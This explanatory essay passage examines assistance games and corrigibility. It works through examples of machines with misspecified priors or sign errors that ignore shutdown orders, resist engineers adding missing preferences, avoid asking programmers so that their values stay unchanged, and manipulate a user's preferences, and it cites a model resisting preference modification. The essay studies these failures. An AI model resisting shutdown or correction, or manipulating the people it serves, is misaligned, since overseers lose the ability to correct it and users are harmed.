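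Commenters on the essay object that MIRI relies on a theory of rational agents that fits few real ones. Humans, companies and language models depart from expected-utility maximisation, and people seem to revise what they want in response to experience, not only what they believe. This may be a good reason to doubt MIRI's claims about intelligent systems in general, but it has less force for assistance-game agents, which maximise expected reward by definition.

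The commenters also argue about evidence from language models. MIRI mentions a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted modification of its preferences, and regards this as what it had predicted. One commenter points to a later study which found that equally capable models needn't behave this way. Neither result is much evidence about assistance games, because nobody built these models to maximise reward under an explicit prior over what people want.

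### Whether the uncertainty ever runs out

In a 2022 interview for the magazine article *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell said that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives "is permanent". If he is right, a machine will never be fully updated in the sense of being certain, and the problem won't arise. He thinks something similar is true of people, who aren't born with fixed reward functions either.

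A machine will defer to people only if its uncertainty about their preferences is permanent and it can still reduce that uncertainty by learning more. If it can't learn any more, it acts on its estimate. Russell's argument therefore requires people to remain a source of new information, which is plausible if their preferences keep changing.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, models a repeated game in which the preference parameter can change from round to round. The human sees each round's value, but the assistant never does. The paper measures the assistant's success by "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward the pair collects and what the best joint policies in hindsight would have collected. The assistant can learn to respond better to what the human does, but it can't work out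 her preferences once and for all and then ignore her.

So the human always has something to tell the machine, though this doesn't give her a veto. Suppose the machine knew last year that Harriet wanted vegetables and thinks there is a 10% chance each year that she will change her mind and want a meadow instead. If it plants vegetables again without asking, the average result is 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 20 = 79. If it proposes vegetables and does nothing when she refuses, and she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, the result is

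$$81(1-e) - 2e = 81 - 83e.$$

This is less than 79 if $e$ is above about 2.4%, so the machine will stop deferring to anyone who makes mistakes more often than that, even though it never becomes certain. Permanent uncertainty keeps the benefit of listening above zero, but whether the machine defers depends on how large that benefit is.

### If the final estimate is right

A defender of assistance games can also accept that the machine will one day stop deferring, and question whether that is bad. If Harriet does want a meadow and the machine is the better gardener, she gets 90 instead of 60 when it ignores the switch. On this view, fully updated deference isn't a separate problem, because the machine harms people only if its prior excluded what they want or its evidence misled it, and those errors would spoil almost any design. A prior that gives some probability to the truth avoids the first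 error, and a more capable machine should be less easily misled.

Critics reply that people want an off switch because they don't know how to write a prior that would lead the machine to learn the right preferences. If they did, they could build the machine and let it run. Greater capability won't make up for a bad prior, because it helps the machine avoid mistakes about facts, while the prior helps determine what counts as a mistake about preferences. The argument from fully updated deference succeeds against the hope that uncertainty would keep the machine safe even if designers got the prior wrong. It doesn't show that assistance games are a bad way to learn what people want.

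The argument also leaves open how soon a machine would run out of things to learn. Uncertainty could be useful while machines are still far from that point. If research on how people make decisions kept up with advances in AI, designers could keep improving the prior, so that the machine's best guess was good enough for whatever people trusted it to do at the time. They would have to replace or edit the machine at each stage, while it was still willing to let them or too weak to stop them.

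Russell thinks that even a somewhat inaccurate final estimate could be good enough. In the exchange on Astral Codex Ten, he considers a prior that excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, meaning that maximising it would give people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. He says this is probably far better than they would manage unaided. He also rejects the complaint that replacing a list of human values with a rule for learning them only moves the difficulty elsewhere. He compares the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm that provably works is real progress.

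Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule is probably much simpler than the preferences it would learn, and that looking for one is progress towards a machine that people would never need to stop, but he denied that it is progress towards one they *can* stop. If the designers left out one line of code, he wrote, the result "would not let you shut it down or edit that line back in". He also expects the errors to be much larger than 0.1%. He thinks any rule that anyone can now state would lead to an average so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

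The blog's author concluded that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Russell thinks this could happen only if a designer gave zero probability to everything except some very bad possibilities, which should never happen. Yudkowsky thinks it is the normal outcome. The machine's own calculation can't be used to settle the disagreement, because the machine would still have calculated an expected value of 90 for staying on if Harriet had wanted a pond all along and ponds weren't on its list.

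## When the machine's model of human preferences is wrong

Suppose a gardening machine has a list of what Harriet might want, and ponds aren't on it. The machine will never dig one for her, however much she wants it. Bayes' rule can still make it as certain as if it had found her true preferences, even though nothing on its list fits her well. Its incentive to defer to her then shrinks, whether or not the certainty is justified.

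### Certain of the wrong flavour

Suppose a household machine buys ice cream for Harriet and learns her tastes from what she picks at the shop. The machine's designer allowed for only two kinds of people, and Harriet is neither:

| | Chocolate | Vanilla | Strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Harriet picks | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Candidate 1: vanilla lover | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Candidate 2: strawberry lover | 30% | 10% | 60% |

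The machine starts with even odds. Each time Harriet picks vanilla, the odds in favour of the vanilla lover go up by a factor of six, because that candidate picks vanilla 60% of the time and the other only 10%. Each time she picks strawberry, they go down by a factor of six. After 100 typical choices, the odds are

$$\left(\tfrac{30}{30}\right)^{80} \times \left(\tfrac{60}{10}\right)^{15} \times \left(\tfrac{10}{60}\right)^{5} = 6^{10},$$

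or about 60 million to one that Harriet is a vanilla lover. Her eighty chocolate choices would tell a shopkeeper all he needed to know, but they have no effect on the odds, since both candidates pick chocolate equally often.

The vanilla lover is a terrible explanation of this record. Such a person would pick vanilla about 60 times in 100, give or take five or so, and Harriet picked it 15 times. But Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with each other, so one can win by an enormous margin just by being less bad than the other. If people choose with true frequencies $p(x)$, and each choice is independent of the last, a Bayesian machine ends up certain of the candidate $q$ with the smallest value of

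$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for a perfect fit. It is 0.54 for the vanilla lover and 0.72 for the strawberry lover. Only the gap between the two figures determines how fast the machine becomes certain.

The machine can become confident even when the evidence is balanced. If Harriet liked vanilla and strawberry equally, she might easily pick vanilla 12 times and strawberry 8 times in her first 100 choices. The machine would then put the odds at about 1,300 to one in favour of vanilla.

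The machine also serves her worse as it learns. If both candidates are noisily rational, with values that produce the percentages in the table, the machine's best purchase at even odds is chocolate, the right ice cream for her. Chocolate is the safest compromise because it is both candidates' second choice. Once the machine is more than about 61% sure that she is the vanilla lover, vanilla becomes the better purchase by its own estimate. Seeing her choose vanilla once raises its confidence from 50% to 86%, which is enough to make it switch to the wrong ice cream.

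Harriet can ask for chocolate, but the machine expects vanilla lovers to pick chocolate 30% of the time, so it treats her request as a slip. If she objects to the vanilla, she may get another flavor she didn't ask for. Suppose the machine expects strawberry lovers to object to vanilla 80% of the time and vanilla lovers 2%. Each objection then divides the odds that she is a vanilla lover rather than a strawberry lover by 40. After the fifth, the machine concludes that she probably prefers strawberry and starts buying it.

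### A sign error and an ignored shutdown order

A programmer can also make a mistake in the code. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) uses small games to work out how an agent then responds to a shutdown order. CIRL is the older name for assistance games.

In the first game, the human's preferences depend on a number $\theta$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only she knows which. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 to her, or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. She tells it which to take, but it makes the final choice. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine value the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The machine doesn't account for this possibility.

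A faulty machine values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever she orders. In half of these cases, or 5% of all games, $\theta$ is 1 and she loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2 in the other games, the average is negative no matter how well she plays. With the best possible orders it is −1.05, compared with 1.5 if the machine were never faulty.

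The faulty machine dismisses her order much as the other machine dismissed the request for chocolate. It assumes that she nearly always orders the best action and picks at random less than 1% of the time. The risky action is best for both values of $\theta$ according to its flipped formula, so it treats an order to play safe as a random slip. Such a slip is equally likely under either value, so the machine learns nothing from it.

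Carey then lets the human order the machine to shut down after it has started the risky action. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty machine calculates that continuing is worth 2 or 54, so it carries on and the average is still negative. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to shut down whenever the human orders it to, she can order the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working machine obeys the first order and earns 1. A faulty one ignores the first order but has to obey the second, and earns 0. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This safeguard fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the shutdown order applies.

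These games don't contradict the theorem about the off switch, which assumes that the machine's posterior is right. Carey doubts that designers can meet that assumption. A machine would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values is far beyond any computer. Designers would need shortcuts, all of them free of bugs and misunderstandings. *The Veto Variable* concludes that a wrong prior can leave a machine incorrigible even within the framework meant to prevent it.

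A shutdown button is meant to stop the machine when everything else has gone wrong, so a button that works only if the prior and the reward function are correct is not much use as a last resort. Any method fails if programmers implement it badly, and Carey chose the 10% for illustration, not as an estimate. Ordinary testing would probably catch a flipped sign, but a missing candidate is harder to catch because the people who write the tests also didn't think of it.

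### Orders that the machine can't explain

Carey adapted his games from a model in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell also co-wrote. In each round, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions. The robot sees the order, then takes the action it estimates to be best. Every action has features, such as a hotel's price and its distance from the station. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and only the person knows the weights.

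If the robot's model is correct, acting on its estimate does at least as well on average as always obeying. Milli and colleagues also prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. A rational person never makes a mistake, so the robot can rule out any preferences under which one of her orders, including the latest, was not the best one. The latest order is then best under all the preferences that remain, and therefore best on average, so the robot follows it.

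If the person giving orders sometimes makes mistakes, the robot gradually learns the weights in her preferences and ends up following her orders only when they are right. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's obedience fell over time while its advantage over a blindly obedient robot grew. With a more error-prone person, the advantage took longer to appear because her orders were poorer evidence of her preferences, but it was eventually larger.

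Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. A robot with extra features, irrelevant to what the person wanted, obeyed more often than one with the right list and still reached the full advantage in the end. A robot with missing features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than by simply following orders.

Leaving out something a person cares about can be a worse error than including something she doesn't. Suppose Harriet cares about price and noise, but the robot considers only price. She orders the middle-priced of three hotels because it is quiet. If the robot thinks she likes low prices, it ranks the cheapest hotel first, and if it thinks she likes high prices, it ranks the most expensive first. No weight on price makes the middle hotel the single best choice, so the robot won't book it however often she asks. A robot that considers price,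 noise and the colour of the front door can explain her order and follow it. It will learn from her later orders that she doesn't care about the door.

The robot's method of estimation matters too. If its model is right, the best robot averages over its posterior. A simpler robot ignores the prior and picks the preference weights that make the orders so far most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). Milli and colleagues show that, if the size of the weights is limited, the simpler robot obeys the person's first order whenever some weights would make that order best. The averaging robot may not, because its prior can outweigh a single order. If the designers misjudge how error-prone the person is, the averaging robot's behavior may change, but the simpler robot's does not. The simpler robot may therefore be safer in practice, even though it is slightly worse in theory.

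### Errors about how people choose

Giving the machine more features won't help if it is wrong about how Harriet's preferences lead to her choices. Suppose she always takes whichever tub is at the front of the freezer. A machine that assumes she chooses by taste will infer that she prefers whatever the shop puts there.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general situation. The machine has a model $f$ that predicts behaviour from a reward function, and the person's behaviour really follows some other rule $g$. With unlimited data, the machine settles on a reward function $R_h$ that satisfies

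$$f(R_h) = g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is her true reward function. The machine predicts her behaviour perfectly, so it has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong, but $R_h$ may be far from $R^*$. Researchers have tried to make $f$ more accurate by adding known human biases to it or by learning it from data. Skalse and Abate think that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of errors, except possibly in narrow domains, and ask how much error the machine can tolerate.

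*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all possible policies in the same order. The analysis covers the usual models of human choice, including the perfectly rational and the noisily rational human. If the machine is even slightly wrong about how quickly the person discounts the future, or about how her actions affect the world, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large.

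An invented example shows how a small mistake about discounting can lead a machine to misjudge what a person wants. Suppose Harriet doesn't care about being in the kitchen, and each visit lasts one step. The machine believes that she values each step at 94% of the one before. It could then explain her behaviour by a reward of 940 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. When she enters, the later penalty is worth 940 to her, so the two cancel out. But if her real rate is 95%, the penalty is worth 950, and each visit appears to leave her worse off by 10. If her real likes and dislikes are worth only 1 or 2, this error outweighs them. A machine that planned for her using these inferred rewards and the correct rate would keep her out of the kitchen.

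Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading for the noisily rational model. If Harriet picks tea 50.1% of the time and coffee 49.9%, and the machine swaps the two figures, it infers that she prefers coffee. Skalse and Abate's measure counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores how much is at stake. The error may not matter much in practice, since someone so evenly split is probably close to indifferent. But she might instead care a great deal and choose very erratically, and the machine can't tell which from her choices alone.

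If the machine is wrong only about $\beta$, which measures how error-prone the noisily rational human is, it still ranks all policies correctly. But its incentive to defer to her also depends on how much is at stake and how often she errs, so it could learn what she likes best and still be wrong about when to defer.

These worst-case results show that some wrong reward function fits the data, not that a machine would choose it. Under a prior that favoured simple reward functions, one with huge offsetting rewards for using the kitchen would be very unlikely. Skalse and Abate accept that a restricted set of candidates, or a less demanding measure of distance, might avoid some of the problems, but note that a restricted set still has to contain the true reward function. They recommend that designers examine learned reward functions carefully, combine behaviour with other sources of data, and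 use planning methods that allow for errors in the reward.

### Widening the set of candidates

The obvious way to fix the ice-cream machine is to add the possibility that Harriet is a chocolate lover to its model. This possibility can start with a low probability. Suppose the odds start at a million to one against Harriet being a chocolate lover who picks exactly as she does, rather than a vanilla lover. Each chocolate choice multiplies the odds in favor of the chocolate lover by 8/3, and the two possibilities become equally likely after about 26 typical choices. If the starting probability is zero, no number of choices will raise it.

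The new candidate doesn't need to match Harriet exactly. One who picks chocolate 60% of the time, vanilla 25% and strawberry 15% has a divergence of only 0.10 from her real choices, compared with 0.54 for the vanilla lover. The machine would soon settle on this rough candidate and buy chocolate. This supports Russell's view that a prior can exclude the true preferences and still do little harm if it includes something close, but the designer has to have thought of including a candidate who prefers chocolate.

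A wide set of candidate goals is also hard to compute with, and until recently researchers had tested assistance games with about ten or twenty. For *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, again including Russell, built a Minecraft game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The player and the assistant build a house together, but only the player can see the plan. Both can place and break blocks on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. They share a single reward, which rises by 1 for each correct change and falls by 1 for each incorrect one.

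No computer could update $10^{400}$ separate probabilities, so the assistant uses a neural network to predict which block the player wants in each position and what the player will do next. It then searches ahead through possible moves, much as chess programs do. A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at the same task. The assistant it trained didn't know the plan and got most blocks wrong at first, so it learned to build almost nothing.

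The researchers also needed a model of the player to train the assistant with, and they compared eight. Two of these had learned by reinforcement learning to build the house as well as possible. After five minutes they had finished about 96% of it on average, while real people had finished 42%. These two models predicted people's actions badly, and the assistants trained with them were the worst. The best assistants were trained with models that imitated recordings of only five people and added some planning. Those models built at close to human speed. This is practical evidence for the worry about behaviour models, though here the error made the assistant less helpful rather than harmful.

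With the best of these models as the player, the assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants and rated their helpfulness out of 5. The assistance-game assistant averaged 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human 4.0.

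Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections, such as the one to the overly tall walls. Here uncertainty works as Russell hopes, because the assistant treats a small correction as evidence about the whole plan. But the assistant gives some probability to every type of block in every position, so the goals it considers include every possible house. A player who wanted something else, such as to be left alone to build slowly, would be in Harriet's position at the ice-cream shop. The players had no off switch, so the study didn't test whether the assistant would accept being stopped.

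Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the standard method's assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, to give it a clearer signal. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting and placing the blocks itself. A shared payoff removes that motive, but an engineer could easily drop it to make training work better.

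### Noticing that nothing fits

Nobody can list everything that people might want, so designers also need a machine that becomes less confident when all its candidates fit badly. One method is to discount the evidence. If the ice-cream machine raised each factor in its calculation to the power of one tenth, its odds after 100 choices would be 6 to 1 instead of 60 million to 1. It would be less sure but would still buy vanilla.

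Another option is to add a "none of the above" candidate who picks each flavour a third of the time. This candidate describes Harriet crudely, but better than the vanilla lover does. After 100 typical choices, the machine would favour it over the vanilla lover by about 280 to one. The designer could then tell the machine to follow orders whenever it favours this candidate over the others.

The designer has to include that instruction because the machine could otherwise conclude that Harriet is choosing at random. In the noisily rational model, that may be why someone picks every flavour equally often. A machine that reached this conclusion would have no reason to consult her, just as the self-driving car had no reason to consult the toddler. When her behaviour doesn't fit the model, either the model has left something out or she doesn't know what she is doing. For safety, the machine should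 start by assuming that the model is incomplete.

Milli and colleagues give their robot a way to check whether its model of human preferences is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever they are. After each one, it computes the maximum likelihood estimate of the human's preferences from that order alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action using that estimate. If the model has enough features, the actions should nearly always match. If they differ too often, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and goes on obeying. In simulations, robots with missing features did better with the check than without it, and robots with all the features did just as well with it as without it.

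With the check, Harriet would get what she asked for. Chocolate isn't the favourite of either candidate, so about eight of her first ten orders would fail, and the machine would then stop using its model and follow her orders.

Carey describes a robot that would pass the check and still do harm. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but a bug makes the robot treat both as the same action. The robot compares its predictions with its own record of her choices, which doesn't distinguish the two actions, so its predictions always look correct. After the trial period, it performs the "same" action itself and always does the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

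The timing of the check is also a weakness, because an omission might matter only later, for example when Harriet first thinks of a pond in her third year with the gardening machine. A robot could repeat the check indefinitely, but during each trial period it would have to obey even orders it was confident were mistakes. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that until then designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

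### A false belief or a separate aim

A machine fails a chocolate lover if it buys her vanilla and treats her protests as mistakes. Russell's defenders and critics can agree on that and still disagree about whether the machine has an aim independent of hers, in the sense defined earlier, or only a false belief about what she wants.

The argument that the machine has a false belief starts with how it would behave if things were different. If Harriet had mostly picked strawberry, it would have bought strawberry. If its designer had included the possibility that she loves chocolate, even at odds of a million to one against, it would have been buying chocolate within weeks, with the same aim. The coffee-fetching robot wouldn't change its behavior in either case. A machine that buys her vanilla is also failing by the standard of its own game. It can aim at the right thing even if the right idea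 isn't available to it. Before anyone knew about bacteria, doctors operated with dirty hands and killed many patients. They couldn't have suspected the cause, but they were still trying to save lives.

Critics can answer that those doctors, unlike the machine, had an idea of health that didn't come from their theories. When patients kept dying, a doctor could therefore suspect that all the current theories were wrong. The ice-cream machine represents "what Harriet wants" only through its two candidates. It acts on an average over them, which doesn't include her real preferences. Those affect the machine only through her behaviour, which it interprets by rules that somebody else wrote. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar objection to assistance games, arguing that such a system "still optimizes against a fixed model of human preferences", even if the model includes uncertainty.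 By the machine's calculation, vanilla counts as success although Harriet wants chocolate. On this view, its aim is to satisfy whichever candidate her choices resemble more, which matches her aim only if the designer wrote a good list.

Carey's sign error supports the critics even more strongly. A machine with this error could learn the exact value of $\theta$ and still prefer the risky action, because the error is in the formula that turns $\theta$ into a reward. Even if one calls this a false belief about how $\theta$ relates to what the human wants, no evidence can change it, because the machine assigns no probability to that relation.

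It is more useful to distinguish errors that Harriet can correct from errors that only an engineer can. If the machine gives the truth even a tiny probability, she can correct it by continuing to choose chocolate, and it is natural to call the error a "false belief". If the machine gives the truth zero probability, or the error is in the reward formula, nothing she says or does will correct it. The machine then behaves as though it had an aim of its own, even though its designers meant it to serve hers. It also has an incentive to resist the engineer who comes to add chocolate to the list, because it expects, at odds of 60 million to one, that the change would make it buy Harriet the wrong ice cream.

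## What human behaviour leaves undecided about human preferences

A better list of candidates would have fixed the machine that bought Harriet vanilla. Now suppose that a machine has a complete list and a perfect record of what Harriet does in every situation. Her behaviour may still not completely settle the machine's aim. The earlier test for an independent aim was whether the machine's idea of success would change if Harriet were different. We can also keep Harriet the same and change the designer. If two designers who see the same behaviour build machines with different aims, part of the aim comes from the designers.

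### The chess player who blunders

Russell writes in Science Focus that people make mistakes at chess because of their mental limitations, so a machine shouldn't conclude from a player's mistake that she prefers to lose. To avoid that conclusion, the machine needs some idea of how people actually make decisions, and Russell admits that "we are mostly in the dark" about this.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. An observer sees only her policy $\pi$, which is what she does in each situation. A pair $(p, R)$ fits her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

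Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. The chess player's games therefore fit all of these descriptions:

| What she wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Fairly well, with some blunders |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly |
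| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever she wants |
| To avoid every move she makes | She always picks what she wants least |
| To lose | Fairly badly, with some moves that help her lose |

Watching more games won't help, because all five descriptions predict the same moves in every game. The vanilla lover and the strawberry lover would at least buy different things, but here nothing the player does can shift the odds among the descriptions from where the designer set them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to two physical theories whose predictions are identical. A physicist can use either theory, but the choice of reward function matters a great deal because the machine will act on it.

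Suppose the machine has narrowed the table down to the first and last rows, whose reward functions are $R$ and $-R$, and gives the first a probability of $w$. Its estimate is

$$wR + (1-w)(-R) = (2w-1)R.$$

The machine helps her win if $w$ is above one half and helps her lose if $w$ is below it. She can't change $w$ by protesting either, since someone who reliably acts against her own wishes would protest in the same way, so the designer's prior determines which of the two the machine does.

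### Simple explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the natural remedy, Occam's razor, doesn't pick out the sensible planner-reward pair. Under this remedy, the designer gives simpler explanations a higher prior probability. They measure the complexity of a pair, written $K(p,R)$, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

A program that outputs any fitting pair can output the policy with a little extra code, because it only has to apply $p$ to $R$. A program that outputs the policy can, with a little more code, output an absurd pair, such as a perfect planner and a wish to make exactly these moves. So for every fitting pair,

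$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(p,R) + c,$$

where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. No explanation can be much simpler than the absurd ones. Reversing the sensible pair takes only two minus signs, so the player who wants to lose is about as simple as the one who wants to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include such differences. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and all of it depends on what counts as a reasonable language, since somebody could invent one that describes the sensible pair in a single letter. But the result about minus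 signs doesn't need the conjecture, and a machine's inability to tell a wish from its opposite is already a serious problem.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Observation alone can't supply these. A designer who programs the machine to expect a noisily rational human has made such an assumption, and it rules out from the start the player who wants to lose.

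Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a better assumption, resource rationality, which treats apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and computing power. On this view, the chess player blundered because she couldn't search every line of play, and a move she considered for twenty minutes is better evidence of what she wants than one she made in five seconds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that simplicity leaves unsolved. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. Even if resource rationality works, the designer still has to assume it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend it partly for its normative appeal, as a way of trying to make sense of people as rational.

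Chess is an easy case because everybody agrees on what a blunder is. Suppose that Harriet says every evening that she wants to go running before work, but stays in bed every morning. One designer thinks she stays in bed out of weakness of will, so his machine gets her up. A second designer thinks she doesn't mean what she says in the evening, so the second designer's machine lets Harriet sleep. Both machines predict everything Harriet says and does, but they have different aims.

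Asking a person what she wants only produces more behaviour to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. *The Specification Trap* similarly argues that someone who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment or a momentary whim, or may have misunderstood the options, and that the record of the choice looks the same in each case.

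A defender of Russell could reply that Harriet's sister would also need assumptions to understand her, and nobody would say that the sister had an aim of her own just because she interprets Harriet's behaviour. That is right, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still shows that Harriet's behaviour isn't the sole source of the machine's aim. It doesn't show that the machine will aim at something she rejects, and a designer with ordinary good sense will usually interpret her well.

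### Robbie leaves without making dinner

When a machine serves more than one person, the designer has to decide how much each of them counts. Russell illustrates this with Robbie, an expensive robot that Harriet has bought. She comes home very hungry after a day without lunch and asks him to make dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and that he is leaving now, and asks her to make her own dinner.

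Robbie isn't selfish, and he hasn't misunderstood Harriet. Say that she gets 10 if he cooks and 7 if she has to cook for herself, while a stranger gets 8 if Robbie comes to help and 1 if he doesn't. If Robbie gives Harriet's interests a weight of $w$ and the stranger's $1-w$, he stays when

$$10w + 1(1-w) > 7w + 8(1-w),$$

which requires $w$ to be above 0.7. A Robbie with equal weights leaves, and a more loyal one makes dinner. Harriet's behaviour shows how much she wants her dinner and the stranger's shows how much he needs help, but neither shows what $w$ should be.

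*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that serves several people. The robot combines these people's rewards using a social welfare function that its designers choose. A utilitarian function adds the rewards, while an egalitarian one counts only the lowest. If one plan gives two people rewards of 9 and 1 and another gives them 4 each, the utilitarian robot picks the first plan and the egalitarian robot picks the second.

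A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi narrows the choice. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, it assumes that the machine and all the people obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The machine must then maximise a weighted sum,

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people she would be should consider herself equally likely to be any of them.

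Equal weights also require a common scale. If a designer doubles every number in Harriet's reward function, her ranking of the options stays the same. The change makes no difference if a machine serves only her, but it doubles her influence if a machine adds her rewards to other people's. Fickinger and colleagues deal with this in one of their models by assuming that each person's rewards add up to 1. Someone who cares about only one of ten options then values it at 1, while someone who likes all ten equally values each at 0.1. That may be a fair way to treat people, but it is assumed rather than learned from their behaviour.

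Serving several people also gives each of them a reason to mislead the robot. In the original game, Harriet and the robot shared one payoff, so she gained nothing by deceiving it. With several people, she wants to maximize her own reward, while the robot maximizes the combined reward. Russell mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being whose joys and miseries are so much greater than other people's that a utilitarian would give it a grossly unequal share. Even if no utility monsters exist, people could pretend to be them. Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem by Allan Gibbard to show that such deception is hard to prevent. If the robot chooses among more than two outcomes and no single person controls the choice, someone can generally gain by misrepresenting her preferences.

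In a second paper of the same name, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) suggest a partial remedy. People first do some of the work themselves and live with the results, so a misleading demonstration leaves the person who gives it worse off. In a vote with three people and three options, this reduces the share of preferences that allow manipulation from a third to a ninth. The robot gets more reliable evidence of what each person wants, but the designers still have to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

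They may also have to decide which preferences count at all. Russell asks whether machines should ignore sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Most people would probably say yes, but a machine that ignored a sadist's cruel wishes would deliberately not aim at what he wants.

### Preferences that change

A similar problem arises within a single life. Russell cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argues that each of us has an experiencing self and a remembering self, which disagree about how desirable an experience is. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), another paper Russell co-wrote, gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can know exactly what she wanted on both occasions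 and still not know which request to follow.

A machine might also influence what it learns to value. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses an example based on a comedian's choice between cake and death. An agent considers it equally likely that baking cakes is good or that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right. It has worked out that they would say "cake".

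The agent doesn't ask, because asking would lower its score. If it asked, it would value only cake, bake one and score 1. Without asking, it stays evenly divided between valuing cake and valuing death, and causes three deaths for a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The fault is in how the agent learns. It knows what the answer would be, but its values change only if it hears the answer. An agent that treated the answer as evidence would already be sure that cake is right. Armstrong therefore requires that no action should change the agent's expected future probability that a given set of values is correct, a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". He shows that the rule must also hold conditional on any fact the agent might learn. Otherwise, the agent could avoid hearing that the right option is the harder one, even if it did not know whether that option was cake or death.

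In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) generalise this with the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. Rewards are easier to get as a banker, who gets 10, than as a doctor, who gets 1. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her own goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable. If the right career is a fact about the world that both parents report correctly, she gains nothing by choosing whom to ask, and the process is uninfluenceable.

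The basic assistance game fixes $\theta$ before the machine does anything, so the machine can learn what Harriet wants but can't affect it. This is an advantage over an agent that adopts whatever values it hears, but it depends on Harriet's preferences staying the same. If the machine can change them, its uncertainty about them doesn't protect her, because the machine can do well by making her easier to please.

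Carroll and colleagues show how this could happen with a recommendation system that can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. By his original preferences, the first exposure is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he values each exposure at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0. Over ten rounds, a system that scores each round by Bob's preferences at the time gets −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by converting him, and his approval then counts as evidence that it did the right thing.

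A designer could have the machine judge everything by Bob's original preferences. That would protect him, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the machine would keep supplying him with conspiracy theories and wouldn't help him change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable course.

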